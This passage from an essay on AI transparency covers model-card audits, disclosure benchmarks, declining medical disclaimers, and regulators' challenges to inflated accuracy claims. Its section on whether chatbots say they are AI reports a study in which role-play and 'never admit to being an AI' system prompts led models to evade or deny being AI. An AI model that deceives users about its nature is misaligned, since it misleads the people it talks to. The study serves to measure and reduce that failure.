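All ten cards had information about training or evaluation, and almost all stated intended uses. Fewer gave limitations or unsuitable uses. None described how the model explains its outputs, how anyone had tested the accuracy of those explanations, or how users would know that they were dealing with an AI. Ten cards are too few for reliable percentages, and the sample probably makes developers' disclosure look better than it usually is, since other researchers had singled out half of the cards as good.

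Another audit gave higher marks. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU AI Act's documentation requirements. The average was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. Apertus 70B, which the Swiss AI project designed with the Act in mind, came first with 38.

Two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models scored 31 out of 42, or 74%, while Meta scored 31 out of 100 in the Stanford index for Llama 4. Both results may be fair, since the models and the questions were different. A buyer who sees "74% transparent" in a brochure needs to know the questions to interpret the score.

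### Whether chatbots say that they are AI

AI systems also disclose information in their answers, which researchers can test directly. For *Disclosure by Design* (2026), Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked six models questions such as "Are you a human?" They combined 20 wordings of the question with 35 system prompts and ran each combination ten times, for 7,000 tests per model. Another model classified the replies. Only a clear statement of being an AI counted as disclosure, so a reply such as "that's kinda deep for me" did not count.

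The system prompts were of four kinds:

| Kind of system prompt | Example | Result in text conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful assistant | Be a helpful assistant | Most models disclosed almost every time; Hume's EVI did so much less |
| Role-play | Be Jane, aged 20 | Below 50% for most models |
| Immersive | Be Jane and never break character | Lower still |
| Adversarial | Be Jane and never admit to being an AI | Below 1.5% for every model |

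The role-play result is the most worrying for ordinary products, because a deployer could cause the problem by accident. A hospital might name its chatbot Jane to make it friendlier, and a patient who asked whether Jane was a person might get an evasive or even false answer. Adding an instruction to always disclose when asked did not solve the problem, as disclosure stayed below 25% when the adversarial instruction was also present.

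The patient could still learn from an on-screen notice that Jane is an AI, and that notice might satisfy Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Because a telephone call has no screen, Gausen and colleagues also tested two of the models by voice. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while EVI's results were mixed, so developers need to test each medium separately.

The study tested single questions in English, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o from 2024, were old by the time it appeared in March 2026. The researchers released their test, so anyone could run it on current models. They recommend training models to treat honesty about being an AI as a rule that a system prompt can't override, while still allowing them to play a role. A model could then answer yes to "Are you my maths tutor?" but not to "Are you a human?"

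### Disappearing medical disclaimers

Chatbots have also largely stopped warning people that they are not doctors. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images and searched the outputs for disclaimers. The share of answers to the questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025, and the share of image interpretations that included one fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

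The study examined only what the models wrote, so it would have missed a permanent notice on a chatbot's web page. It also doesn't show that patients became worse off. Models became more accurate over the same years, and a warning on every answer can lead people to reject good advice, as the experiments with hedges suggest. But developers saving their warnings for doubtful answers wouldn't explain a rate as low as 1%, unless almost none of the answers were doubtful. A developer that wanted to replace blanket disclaimers with something better would have to show that warnings still appear on the answers most likely to be wrong.

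### Two accuracy claims that regulators challenged

Counting disclosures doesn't show whether they are true. In two American cases, regulators challenged companies' published accuracy figures under consumer protection law, which prohibits deceptive claims about any product.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement and said an investigation had found the company's figures to be "likely inaccurate". The state did not publish its own rate, and Pieces denied wrongdoing, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the figure was.

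Even so, some arithmetic shows how much evidence such a claim needs. If testers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a rate below one in 100,000, they would need

n = 3 × 100,000 = 300,000

summaries without a single severe error. The word "severe" matters too, because a company could lower the rate simply by counting fewer errors as severe.

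Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a measure, it must explain what the measure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell hospitals about the data or models it used in training, the system's intended use, and limitations that it knows about or could reasonably discover. The duty to disclose limitations covers more than the EU's requirement to report "known and foreseeable" circumstances that affect accuracy, because a company can't avoid it as easily by not looking for problems. The settlement binds only Pieces and imposed no fine.

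The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had stronger evidence against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC announced that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose content, little better than chance. Workado had said it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing effectively.

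Workado published a false number and also failed to disclose its tool's knowledge limits. A statement that the tool was suitable only for academic writing would have warned a magazine editor not to rely on it. The FTC's order, which became final in August 2025, forbids Workado from making claims about effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. It also requires the company to keep that evidence and email customers about the settlement. Unlike the Texas settlement, the order does not list limitations that the company must publish.

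Neither case would have arisen if the company had published no figure. Enforcement against false claims may therefore make cautious companies say less, unless another rule requires them to publish error rates.

### Why developers disclose so little

Developers often say that disclosure would help their competitors. Anthropic said it withheld information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Wan and colleagues found this explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that competitors or attackers could combine figures on computing power with other details to work out how it builds its models. It also warned that information about training data could help someone plant harmful material in that data.

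These concerns are plausible for some information, but IBM earned all 34 points in the upstream domain, which covers the most commercially sensitive subjects. It published a cost of about $10 million for one model. IBM may have less to lose than a company with a more advanced model, but its score shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do.

Trade secrecy is a particularly poor reason to hide the limits of what a system knows. Legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that society should protect a trade secret only when disclosure would stop innovators from recovering their investment. If a competitor learned that a lending model was wrong about 40% of freelancers, it would still not know how to build the model. The developer might lose customers by publishing the figure, but it would lose them because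 of the model's performance rather than the theft of an idea.

Companies and public bodies also fear that people will game a system once they know how it works. Cofone and Strandburg list four conditions for this:

- The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure.
- People can change the characteristics that it uses.
- The change costs them less than they gain.
- The change makes them look more eligible without making them more eligible.

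Suppose the freelance illustrator learned that three months without income would get her loan application rejected, and asked her publisher to pay her in monthly instalments. She would be changing the model's input, but only to correct an error in how it assesses her. Cofone and Strandburg count this as a benefit of disclosure, not as gaming.

The threat of lawsuits explains some of what companies leave unpublished better than trade secrecy does. Companies face copyright suits over training data, and a published risk evaluation may also help an injured customer sue. Good test scores, by contrast, attract customers, and developers have little reason to publicize a model's mistakes unless buyers insist. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of capabilities, but only four published evaluations of risks when they released their models.

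Some buyers do insist on disclosure. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 22.5. With so few companies, the differences could have other causes, and Amazon scored only 39 despite selling mainly to businesses. But Bommasani and colleagues report that some developers took part in 2024 because customers had asked about transparency. Others said they told customers more than they told the public, so the index may understate what a large hospital can obtain under a contract. One company declined to take part in 2025 because it thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

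Effort is the least convincing explanation for leaving a model card blank. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each card took about 40 minutes. Software appeared to have automatically filled in nearly 85% of the environmental impact sections in their study, so developers will publish some facts if it takes no effort. Testing a model on freelancers or on Finnish drug names takes much more work than writing down existing results, so effort is a better excuse for not doing those tests.

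The same experiment tested whether a good card increases downloads. After 16 of the models received their cards, their downloads rose by 29%, while downloads of similar models did not change significantly. Downloads of the other 26 rose by only about 2%, the same as in the comparison group, perhaps because the weeks after the change included Thanksgiving. If the larger effect is real, developers gain from documentation in general, but the experiment doesn't show whether they gain from admitting a serious limitation.

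Large developers also have to get lawyers, engineers and executives to agree on what to release, which slows disclosure even when nobody objects. Other organizations hold some of the information, such as how a hospital uses a model.

Weak incentives seem to be the main obstacle to disclosing the limits of what a system knows. To change those incentives, Cofone and Strandburg propose that regulators first obtain a system's error rates for different groups, which reveal little about how the system works. If the errors fell much more heavily on some groups than on others, the company would have to disclose more or justify its secrecy. As it stands, the proposal would not have helped the illustrator, because the lending model's developer had no error rate for freelancers. Regulators would also have to require developers to test their systems on the kinds of people whose applications the systems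 will decide.
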